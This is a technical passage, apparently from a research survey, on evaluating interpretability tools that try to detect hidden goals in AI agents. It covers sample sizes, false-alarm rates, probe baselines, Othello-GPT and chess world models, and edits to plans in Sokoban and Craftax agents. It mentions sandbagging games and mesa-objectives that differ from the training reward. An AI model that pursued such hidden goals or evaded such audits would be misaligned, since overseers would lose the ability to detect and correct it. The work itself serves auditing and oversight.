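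n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² · Var(d) / δ²,

where d is the difference between the two scores on a mouse and δ is the average difference that the test should detect. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. Suppose only the version with the tool is right about 15% of the mice, and only the version without it is right about 5%. Then δ is 0.10, Var(d) is 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10² = 0.19, and the test needs about 150 mice. With a separate group of mice for each version, it would need about 385 per group.

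With only 50 mice, the same calculation gives a detectable difference of about 17 percentage points. A builder who finds no benefit from a tool should report this figure, since the test would often miss a smaller gain.

Asking more questions about each mouse doesn't make up for having few mice. Suppose an auditor makes 20 predictions for each of 50 mice, and the correlation between results for the same mouse is 0.5. The 1,000 predictions carry about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or 95, independent ones. Miller found that accounting for this kind of correlation made the standard error on one reading benchmark three times as large. The same applies to *AuditBench*, which runs its auditor 16 times on each model with each tool. Repeated runs average out the auditor's inconsistency but don't increase the number of models tested.

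### False alarms

Reporting only the hit rate can make an auditor look more useful than it is. Suppose 5 agents in 100 have a hidden goal, and an auditor flags 80% of those agents and 10% of the others. On average, it will raise 4 true alarms and 9.5 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms will be right. The table shows how this percentage changes with the number of agents that have hidden goals.

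| Hidden goals per 100 agents | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 5 | 89% |

An auditor's alarms would look much more reliable in a test where half the agents have hidden goals than they would be where hidden goals are rare. The builder should report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so that others can calculate how reliable an alarm would be in their own situation.

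If 5 agents in 100 have a hidden goal, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 4% for half the alarms to be right. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 90 benign agents with no false alarms, which brings the upper end of the Wilson interval down to 4%. With three benign models, the number in the sandbagging game, the upper end is 56% even if none of them triggers a false alarm.

### What a white-box tool must beat

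The first baseline is the same auditor with the same transcript and budget but without the tool. If the tool doesn't improve on this, its apparent successes may come from evidence that was already in the transcript. Crediting the tool with those successes is the elicitation confounder. *Pando* proves that the possible gain is limited by how much the tool's output adds to what the auditor already has. The output may still contain information that the auditor didn't know how to use. Scoring it directly, without an auditor, can help distinguish these cases.

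The second baseline, for probes, is the same kind of probe trained on the raw observation, such as the pixels of the maze, instead of the network's activations. If the baseline does just as well, the original probe may only be reading information that was already plain in the observation, so its success isn't evidence that the network computed anything. Some probes of agents playing Craftax only matched their baseline.

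This baseline can also expose a faulty test. Suppose a probe is meant to tell cheese-seekers from gem-seekers by their activations at the start of a level. If both kinds of mouse face the same levels, the starting picture contains no clue to the goal, and a probe trained only on that picture should do no better than chance. If it does better, the two groups probably saw different levels, and the main probe may be relying on that difference.

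The third baseline is a probe on an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. Such a network still preserves much of the information in its input, and its mixing of the pixels can make some facts easier for a simple probe to read. A probe on the trained network can therefore beat one on the raw observation without detecting anything the network learned. If it does no better than probes on several untrained networks, there's no evidence that training made the fact easier to read. Colognese's probes for the top right corner failed this test.

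If a probe beats the second and third baselines, training has made the information it detects easier to read. To show that the mouse acts on that information, the auditor still needs to intervene, and should compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size.

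## Testing tools on board games: recovering the state of the board

Board games are good for testing probes and interventions because a short program can compute the position after any list of moves. Much of this work uses Othello-GPT, a small network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Emergent World Representations*.

### How Othello-GPT works

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour, which makes the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times during a game. The list of moves records where each disc landed but not its current colour, so working out the colours requires replaying the game.

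Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer that receives a list of moves, such as "C4", and predicts the next one without being given the board or the rules. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves and another on human championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, the second version's 5.17%, and an untrained network's 93.29%. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

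They then trained probes to label every square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the highest-scoring one, mislabelled at least 20.4% of squares at every layer. The best linear probe on an untrained network mislabelled 26.7%, so training seemed to have made little difference. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, mislabelled only 1.7% at the seventh layer. On the untrained network, its error rate never fell below 25%.

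*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that a flexible probe might be working out the board itself from a record of the moves. The poor results on the untrained network count against this, but interventions provide stronger evidence. Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe gave a different colour for it. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

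These edits covered the fourth through eighth layers. When the researchers changed only one layer, later layers could restore the original colour using information the edit hadn't changed. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that single-layer edits still had some effect, and suggests that the network builds up the board over several layers while already using it to predict moves. An auditor who edits one layer and sees little change therefore can't conclude that the network ignores the information.

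### The wrong labels

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation for the earlier probe results, which had suggested that Othello-GPT stored the board in a complicated, nonlinear form. They probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", according to whether it belonged to the player about to move. Their linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly with these labels and 75.0% with black and white labels.

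A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is then

colour = m × t,

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour even if the activations contain both numbers exactly. A nonlinear probe can learn the multiplication.

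The new labels also made interventions simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" vector to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

The researchers knew the correct colour of every square, but their first choice of labels still misled them about how the network stored the board. The same could happen with goals. If a mouse represents "the nearest object", a probe for "cheese" might do badly even though the mouse's goal is easy to read with a different label.

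A score can also look respectable when it shows very little. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well a classifier could label the squares if it knew who had placed each disc but never flipped any. It was right 80% of the time. In Garg's analysis the linear probe for black and white scored 74%, which is well above the 46% expected by chance but below what the classifier achieved without working out a single flip. Garg calls the simple classifier's score the floor and the best possible score the ceiling, and calculates

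U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The moves determine the board, so the ceiling is 100%. The linear probe for black and white scores −0.30, a nonlinear probe scores 0.45, and the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scores 0.92. Only the last probe comes close to recovering everything the flips add.

Even a correctly decoded board may not explain every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't require computing the whole board. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network therefore seems to use more than one method, and a successful intervention on one doesn't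 rule out the others.

### A yardstick for sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead proposes features of its own. It approximates a vector of activations x as

x ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b,

where each dᵢ is a direction that represents a feature, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant vector. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero, in the hope that each remaining feature will mean something a person can recognise. In an ordinary language model, nobody has a list of the correct features to compare them with.

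Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used board games to supply such a list. They trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders each on Othello-GPT and on a similar network that had learned from 16 million human chess games. Their list contained one property for each kind of piece on each square, such as "there is a white knight on f3", for a total of 768 properties for chess and 128 for Othello. For chess they added properties that matter for strategy, such as whether a piece is pinned.

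They used two metrics, both based on the F₁ score:

- Coverage looks for the single feature that best detects each property, then averages the F₁ scores of these best features over all the properties.
- Board reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find features that are at least 95% precise for some property. It then rebuilds the boards in another 1,000 games from those features alone.

The table gives the best scores for the properties that describe which piece is where.

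| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Sparse autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders' features could rebuild most of the board, but often no single feature corresponded to a given piece on a given square. One likely reason is that some features detect a configuration of several pieces. The linear probes scored higher, but unlike the autoencoders, they were trained with the correct labels.

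Autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on the usual measures of how few features were active at once and how well the network ran on the reconstructed activations, but the larger ones scored higher on the board metrics, which use the known answers. However, Karvonen and colleagues chose the list of properties themselves, so a feature that detects something real but unlisted does not count towards the score. They also avoided the problem with colour labels by using only activations from just before White's move, when "mine" always means white.

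### Testing the rules

A network that follows the rules must apply them as well as store the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for individual neurons that do this. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the board and the latest move, using at most four yes-or-no questions in a row. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Under a typical rule, a neuron is active when one square is empty, the next square on the diagonal holds an opponent's disc and the one after that holds the player's own, which makes the empty square a legal move.

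To check these rules, the researchers switched off the neurons that matched one such pattern. They compared target positions, where that pattern made a move legal, with comparison positions, where a different pattern made the same move legal. For moves to the 48 squares outside the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the target positions and 0.76% of the comparison positions. The neurons clearly contribute to the predictions their rules describe. But in most target positions the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

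In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tried to make chess networks choose illegal moves. They call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves. They trained 24 networks, using six sets of games and four training methods. On ordinary test games, the networks with the largest training sets predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

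The strongest adversary played White and made only legal moves. At each turn, it chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. Starting from 1,000 openings for each network, it forced an illegal move in at least 97% of games against every network trained on random play. A network trained on 16 million human games failed in about 39% of games. But its failure rate rose to 86% when each game began with 60 random legal moves, 30 by each player, so its apparent reliability had depended on positions like those in its training games.

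Another adversary chose moves that would make a board probe as inaccurate as possible. If the network relied on the board the probe read, this attack should have worked well. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, it forced an illegal move 54% of the time, while playing random legal moves did so 67% of the time. When this adversary forced an illegal move from the network trained on human games, the move would have been legal on the probe's board only 19% of the time.

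Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes recovered had no causal role in most of the networks' predictions. Their probes read only the last layer, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the Othello interventions. By that layer, a network may have finished using the board and kept little more than a record of it. In Othello-GPT, the nonlinear probe's error rate rose from 1.7% at the seventh layer to 4.6% at the eighth.

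The choice of training games matters in Othello too. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Vafa and colleagues on the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. This network sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after a different opening that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

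Cao and colleagues studied the version trained on random games and asked whether its activations show when a move breaks a rule. They distinguished three violations: moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap no discs, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and tell the three violations apart, but training the probes required labelled examples.

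The researchers also built a detector that needs no examples of violations. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next,

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖,

where z_t is the vector of activations at move t. It compares each distance with the usual distance at that stage of a legal game, then looks for a change between the four moves before a suspect move and the four that start with it. A randomly chosen illegal move got a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, where 50% is chance. Running the detector on the features of a sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75%. That is too weak for a reliable alarm, and the detector has to wait for three more moves before it can judge one.

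### Why a board isn't a goal

None of these results shows what goal a player has. The most studied version of Othello-GPT was trained to predict random legal moves, so its training didn't favor winning over losing. Karvonen and colleagues left strategic properties out of their Othello tests for this reason. Even if a network does play to win, recovering the board state from it wouldn't show that goal, because a player trying to finish with the fewest discs needs to know where they are as much as one trying to finish with the most.

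Li and colleagues came closest to comparing the two versions' aims by mapping which squares mattered to each version's top prediction. They changed the represented state of one square at a time and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. The important squares in the version trained on random games were almost exactly those that made the move legal, while many other squares also mattered in the championship version. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced player might guess the goal of the network trained on random games from its maps.

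That would be a useful audit, but the goal here is to predict legal moves. The championship version is harder to interpret, because a network that copies strong players may consider the whole board without trying to win. Championship records also include the losers' moves, so a perfect predictor would reproduce their mistakes.

Probing for strategy has similar limits. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes could detect six human concepts, including control of the centre and well-placed knights, in a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. Accuracy reached about 85% in early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% in deep ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the network's thinking becomes less human as it approaches a decision. Alternatively, the early layers may still contain a nearly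 direct copy of the board, from which a probe can compute the concepts itself. In either case, detecting control of the centre would not show which goal the network has, because it helps a player trying to capture the queen as well as one trying to checkmate the king.

A chess experiment in Fauber's *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) is a partial exception, because it tests whether a network can learn an unstated objective. Fauber trained small language models to suggest White's next move from a list of the pieces on the board. At first, the training prompts included a sentence in which Fauber told the model that it was a grandmaster and that its goal was checkmate. Fauber then removed that sentence and trained again on the same positions and moves.

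The results hardly changed. Each of the 1,000 test problems had a legal move that gave check or checkmate. After training on a million examples without the sentence, a model with 125 million parameters suggested such a move in 12% of the problems, and any legal move in 60%. Fauber also found that models often suggested illegal moves that would have given check or checkmate, and concluded that they had learned the objective from the games more easily than the rules.

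The experiment shows that the explicit instruction was unnecessary. But the training moves came from games by masters who were trying to win, and the notation marked every checkmate with "#". A model could learn to copy moves that often end in "#" without pursuing checkmate. When Fauber let a model trained with the original prompts try again until it found a legal move, more than 99% of its final answers were legal, but only 24% gave check or checkmate. The problems were chosen because they had a solution in one move, so a player determined to give checkmate should have done better.

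### What a board-game test of goals would need

The builder would first need players that choose moves to earn a reward, as networks trained to solve Sokoban do, instead of predicting what someone else will play. Under the same Othello rules, one group could earn points for finishing with the most discs, another for the fewest, and a third for occupying corners. For chess, *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2022) provides code for agents that learn by playing themselves on boards of different sizes, along with tools for probing them. The code and tools are designed for groups without large computing budgets, so they could be a practical base for the queen-or-king test that Colognese proposed.

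The builder would then need positions where the best move depends on the goal. Late in an Othello game, when few squares are empty, a program can search every continuation and find the best move under each reward. The builder could use some of the positions where these moves differ to verify the players' goals, and hold back others to score the auditors. Board probes should work about equally well on every group of players, since otherwise a tool might be detecting how accurately a player represents the board instead of which goal it has.

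Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, have already built something similar for rules by training one network on both ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs. The same list of moves can be legal in both games but produce different boards. The network represented both boards in largely the same way, and a small circuit in its middle layers determined which game's rules it applied.

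To test this circuit, the researchers used lists of moves that were legal in both games and looked at the next moves that would be legal in only one. At first, 48% of the probability on those next moves was on moves legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing the circuit's activations one way raised this to 68%, and the other way lowered it to 1%. Switching the circuit off had little effect on overall performance: the probability on legal moves fell from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. A tool for finding goals could likewise identify a part of the network that looks unimportant on average but matters in the few positions where the goals conflict.

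A goal test would also have to account for what the record of moves reveals about the player's goal. If the network reads the whole game so far, its input includes the player's earlier choices, and a probe might only be detecting those. For example, a player that has passed up three corners has already revealed something about its goal. Chawla and colleagues had the same problem, so they compared their probes for the current game with a classifier that was given only the moves. The probes did better than the classifier only from the fifth layer on. The builder of a goal test could make the same comparison, or start every game with random moves and apply the probe before the player has made a choice of its own.

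Finally, the test should change the goal and the board separately. If a tool has found the representation of a player's goal, editing that representation should change the player's move in positions where the old and new goals require different moves, without changing the discs that a board probe detects. Editing one disc should leave the goal unchanged, and the player should choose the best move for that goal on the altered board. The search program can calculate that move in advance, so the builder can check both predictions.

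## Testing tools on game-playing agents: recovering plans and goals

Researchers have tried edits of this kind on agents trained with rewards to play games. In mazes, Sokoban and Craftax, they have often been able to tell where an agent is heading, and sometimes which route it will take. They have found it much harder to identify the agent's purpose in going there.

### The cheese channels

The network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* trained in mazes where the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. About halfway through its 15 convolutional layers, it converts the picture of the maze into 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. The researchers compared these channels across mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 whose high values followed the cheese.

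To test whether these channels affect behaviour, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in the 11 channels with values from another. They then checked whether this changed the network's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the move changed 40% of the time when the values came from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, and 11% of the time when they came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's position.

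The researchers could also redirect the mouse by changing one activation out of 32,768. They picked a square in the maze and set the matching position in channel 55 to +5.5. The later layers then responded roughly as if the cheese were at that square, and the mouse often went there. The edit worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner.

To measure the effect, they took the direct route from the start to the chosen square and calculated

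(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to the i-th of the n moves. The result is a typical probability per move, so routes of different lengths can be compared. On 13-by-13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These aren't the chances of arriving. On a ten-move route, a value of 0.647 means a 1.3% chance of making every move correctly at the first attempt, and 0.695 means 2.6%. A mouse that takes a wrong step can still turn back, so it will arrive more often than that.

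Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit. The researchers had removed the original cheese before making the edits, so it couldn't have weakened their effect. They conclude that the network also tracks the cheese through mechanisms they hadn't found. The edits may also have done worse partly because a single high number in a channel only crudely copies the pattern that real cheese produces.

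The mouse's response shows that it seeks the cheese, since a mouse avoiding cheese would have gone the other way. But the edit changes where the network represents the cheese to be and leaves the mouse's preference for cheese unchanged. *Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents* makes the more general point that changing what an agent represents about the world can redirect it even when its objective is fixed.

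The researchers also knew to look for cheese. The network often goes to the corner instead of the cheese, and they didn't identify the channels responsible for that behavior.

### What probe scores measure

Training a probe requires examples with different labels. A cheese-seeking network has the same goal in every maze, so a probe can't learn to detect that goal from this network alone. Colognese's 2023 experiments tested instead for information that the goal makes useful. The network needs the cheese's position but not the gem's, so a probe on its middle and later layers should locate the cheese more easily than the gem.

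To turn this into a simple audit, Colognese put the mouse in 1,500 mazes with cheese and a gem in random places, let it make one move in each, and recorded the activations. Colognese then trained probes to locate each object and predicted that the mouse was pursuing whichever was easier to locate. The method correctly identified cheese as the goal, and it worked to some extent when a yellow star replaced the gem.

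The two scores aren't quite comparable, because the gem was harder to locate with a probe even in the original picture. It therefore matters that the gem's score was about the same in the cheese-seeker as in a random network. The mouse's own position was even harder to locate in the picture but easy to locate in later layers of the cheese-seeker, which is better evidence that training had made the information available.

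Colognese originally treated probe scores as estimates of mutual information, I(X; Z), which is how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. A reader objected, and Colognese accepted the correction. Let X be the position of the cheese, P the picture and Z the activations at some layer. The network computes Z from P, so

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; P).

The picture already shows exactly where the cheese is, so no layer can contain more information about its location. The trained network's higher score therefore reflects how easily a simple classifier can use that information.

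This objection doesn't invalidate the experiment, because training a mouse to find cheese should make the cheese's position easier to use. But it does make a low score harder to interpret, since the gem's position may still be in the activations in a form that the later layers can use but the probe can't detect.

### Several targets in one maze

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, extends the maze work to Heist, another Procgen game. The agent collects blue, green and red keys in that order, opening a lock with each, and then takes a gem. Its network has five convolutional layers.

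In this network, the same channels responded to all four objects, and their average activation depended on which object lay ahead. Adding a constant to every activation in a layer could redirect the agent. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks, where it could go straight to any object, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. After the researchers added 4.8 throughout one layer, it took the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but only 52% of the time.

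This probably happens because strongly negative activations mark areas the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects things. Adding a constant therefore makes the activations resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. An auditor might report that the edit changed the agent's goal from the blue key to the green one, when it may only have moved the agent along a fixed sequence. According to the write-up, the edit may also work through a different pathway from the one the network normally uses.

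A second edit set the activations to zero in three arms of the maze, and the agent always went to the fourth. When the researchers shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the three zeroed arms, whatever was in them. The edit therefore controls which places the agent visits. Without the shuffling, it would have looked as if the edit controlled which objects the agent wants.

Probes at the third layer identified the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy. In a normal level, however, the keys still on the screen determine the next target, so a probe could infer the target from those keys even if the agent had only learned a fixed order.

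### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a harder test because a good player has to work out a sequence of pushes before making the first one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network, which carries activations forward from one step to the next. The network plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets, and runs its three layers three times before each move. Its designers didn't build in a model of the game or a planning procedure.

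The researchers let the agent finish each level and then labelled every square at every earlier moment. One label gave the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, or "never" if it wouldn't. Another gave the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. These labels describe the agent's future behaviour, so the simulator's record of the current state doesn't contain them.

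Linear probes that used only the activations at a single square predicted both labels far better than probes on the raw observation. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network used the time to improve a plan.

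They then tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short route and a slightly longer one, and edited the activations g at particular squares by adding the probe's vector w for a chosen label:

g′ = g + w.

They added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates on 200 levels of each kind, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

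| Layer edited | Agent's route changed | Random vectors | Box's route changed | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

For the agent's route, results with random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points over five sets of vectors. Some random edits must have worked quite often, so a test with only one random vector could have been misleading.

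Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design, with 1.29 million parameters, and tested it on standard hard levels. Their probe for box directions had an F₁ score of 86.4% and predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. To edit a direction, they made the smallest change that would raise the probe's score for it to a chosen level α:

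h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p),

where h is the vector of activations and p is the probe's weights for that direction. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

This sent the box the chosen way 49.3% of the time. Many failures involved pushes that would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box. The probe for the agent's own direction had an F₁ score of 72.3%, but edits based on it worked only 7.1% of the time. This is much lower than in Bush's experiments, probably because Bush's levels offered two similar routes and the edits there covered several squares at once.

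A year later, the same group found that it could read the plan without probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels in the network's hidden state. They classified 59 as path channels, most of which are active on squares that a box or the agent will later leave in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing so to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

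Directly editing the path channels changed box moves 86.3% of the time and agent moves 53.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes. The researchers argue that the probes had also given weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't cause the moves. The evidence for this comes mostly from the agent's moves, since the improvement for boxes is small.

They also worked out much of the planning procedure from the weights. Groups of weights extend each route a few squares at a time from the boxes and the targets. When a route meets a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it. If two routes lead away from the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The main features of this procedure appeared in four more networks the researchers trained separately. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that Bush's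 probes also worked on larger recurrent networks.

### What the plan is for

An auditor could know every move in this plan without knowing the agent's goal. In Bush's successful edits, the agent still put all the boxes on targets, but by a different route. In the 2024 experiments, the network usually formed a better plan as soon as the researchers stopped forcing a bad one on it. So something other than the current plan must keep the agent working toward a solution.

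The training reward gave 1 point for putting a box on a target, took 1 away for removing it, gave 10 for finishing the level and deducted 0.1 for every step. The agent could be pursuing the points for each box or the points for finishing, or it may have no goal beyond connecting boxes to targets. These goals would lead to the same plan in most levels.

An auditor could easily infer the wrong goal from the agent's behaviour. The agent often walks in circles at the start of a level, which costs it points. It seems to do this to gain time to compute, since Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. An auditor who saw only the circling might conclude that the agent doesn't mind wasting time. On levels where placing the first box too soon can make the puzzle unsolvable, the agent tends to push that box onto a target about four steps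 too early. It avoids this mistake when given six extra steps to compute before moving, which suggests that the mistake doesn't come from a preference for quick points.

In 2024 the group looked for a representation of how good each plan was and didn't find one. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network wasn't comparing plans and choosing the best. Later work found competing routes in the path channels and a way of choosing between them, so the earlier search probably failed because of the probe's limits. The 2025 paper describes the channels as similar to a value function, an estimate of how good a given action would be. It calls the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning that it searches with a mesa-objective of its own.

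This objective differs from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 points for every step. Despite this penalty, longer routes don't have weaker activations. The agent still tends to choose short routes because all the routes grow at a similar speed and the shortest usually connects a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. An auditor who treated the activations as the agent's complete objective would wrongly predict that route length doesn't affect its choices.

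In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they want to be able to tell whether a network is an optimiser and "what its true goal is". They report finding plans, a model of how moves change the board, and "sort of a value function". Their account of how a network plans is unusually detailed, but every agent in these experiments was trained to put boxes on targets, so the results don't show whether the tools could distinguish agents with different goals.

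A builder could test this by adding a second colour of target, then rewarding some agents for covering red targets and others for covering blue ones. An auditor would receive the activations from before the first move of each level and say which colour each agent was pursuing. Some levels should swap the colours without moving the targets, in case an agent has learned to prefer positions rather than colours.

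Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used the Sokoban agent in something close to an auditing game. They gave AI agents the trained network and asked them to investigate whether such networks form internal plans and how those plans guide behaviour. They withheld Bush's results, disabled web access, and marked the final reports against a list of 11 findings. Their own system, in which six agents choose their own lines of research, recovered an average of 8.33 of these. It did best on probing and worse on interventions, and it missed that the network plans from both boxes and targets.

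Bush's paper may have been in the underlying models' training data. However, two other research systems using some of the same models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of the result. The agents had a bigger advantage in being told in the question to look for plans. An auditor investigating an unfamiliar agent wouldn't know to do that.

### Moving weights between agents in Craftax

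Craftax is much less orderly than Sokoban, and an agent playing it needs different things at different times. *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to find and change the goals of a transformer agent with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps. The author first trained linear probes to predict which of several intermediate goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but probes on the raw observation were also accurate. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

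The raw observation does well because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the next useful step obvious. The author infers that the agent doesn't represent these goals explicitly. A more cautious conclusion is that this test couldn't detect such a representation, because the goals were easy to guess from what the agent saw. The failed edits are somewhat better evidence for the author's inference, although they rule out only the vectors the author tried.

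The second method edited the agent's weights. The author trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each on a different reward, such as points only for killing cows, and penalised changes to the weights. The author then ranked the weights by how much they had changed and copied the top ones into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to earn as much under the new reward as the retrained copy. Different sets of weights made it hunt cows, craft torches or build bridges across water.

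The author thinks the agent has goal-specific reflexes, rather than a general planner that stores its current goal in one place. With such a planner, changing that one place should redirect the agent to any goal, but each goal seemed to have its own set of weights. If the agent does rely on reflexes, training it to collect coal mainly strengthens responses to coal that it already had, and the transplant makes one reflex stronger than the others. The author regards the evidence as inconclusive, because the weights could also be used to evaluate actions against particular goals.

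One way to test the reflex explanation would be to put the coal out of sight, behind an unfamiliar series of steps. An agent that can plan to reach coal should sometimes prepare for the journey, while one that only reacts to visible coal should not.

The small number of changed weights is also less surprising than it looks, because the retraining included a penalty for changing many. The transplant installs a goal the author chose, but it doesn't reveal what the agent was pursuing beforehand, which is what an auditor would want to know.

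Agents that see the same thing but pursue different goals would help researchers look for a goal directly. *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* trained a small agent in a 4-by-4 grid to pick up a blue key, then a purple key, then a blue one again, switching the target after every 15 rounds of play. At the end of most phases, the agent earned an average of 0.9 to 0.95 points out of a maximum of about 1. The saved versions form pairs with similar skills and different goals, so a researcher can compare their activations on identical grids. The write-up covers only the training, and the author had not yet looked for the goals.

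### Subgoals in a model that predicts actions

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained a transformer to predict the next action in records of agents moving around a grid world. The agents had to visit coloured squares in a particular order. The records contained what each agent saw and did, but not which squares it was trying to reach.

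Linear probes could nevertheless decode the agent's current subgoal from the transformer's activations. The probability they assigned to the correct subgoal rose as the agent's moves provided more evidence. Their accuracy increased up to the fourth of the six layers and stayed high in the last two.

The researchers then learned a matrix U for each subgoal, using behaviour labelled with the subgoals, and applied it to the activations e at one layer:

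e ← e + Ue.

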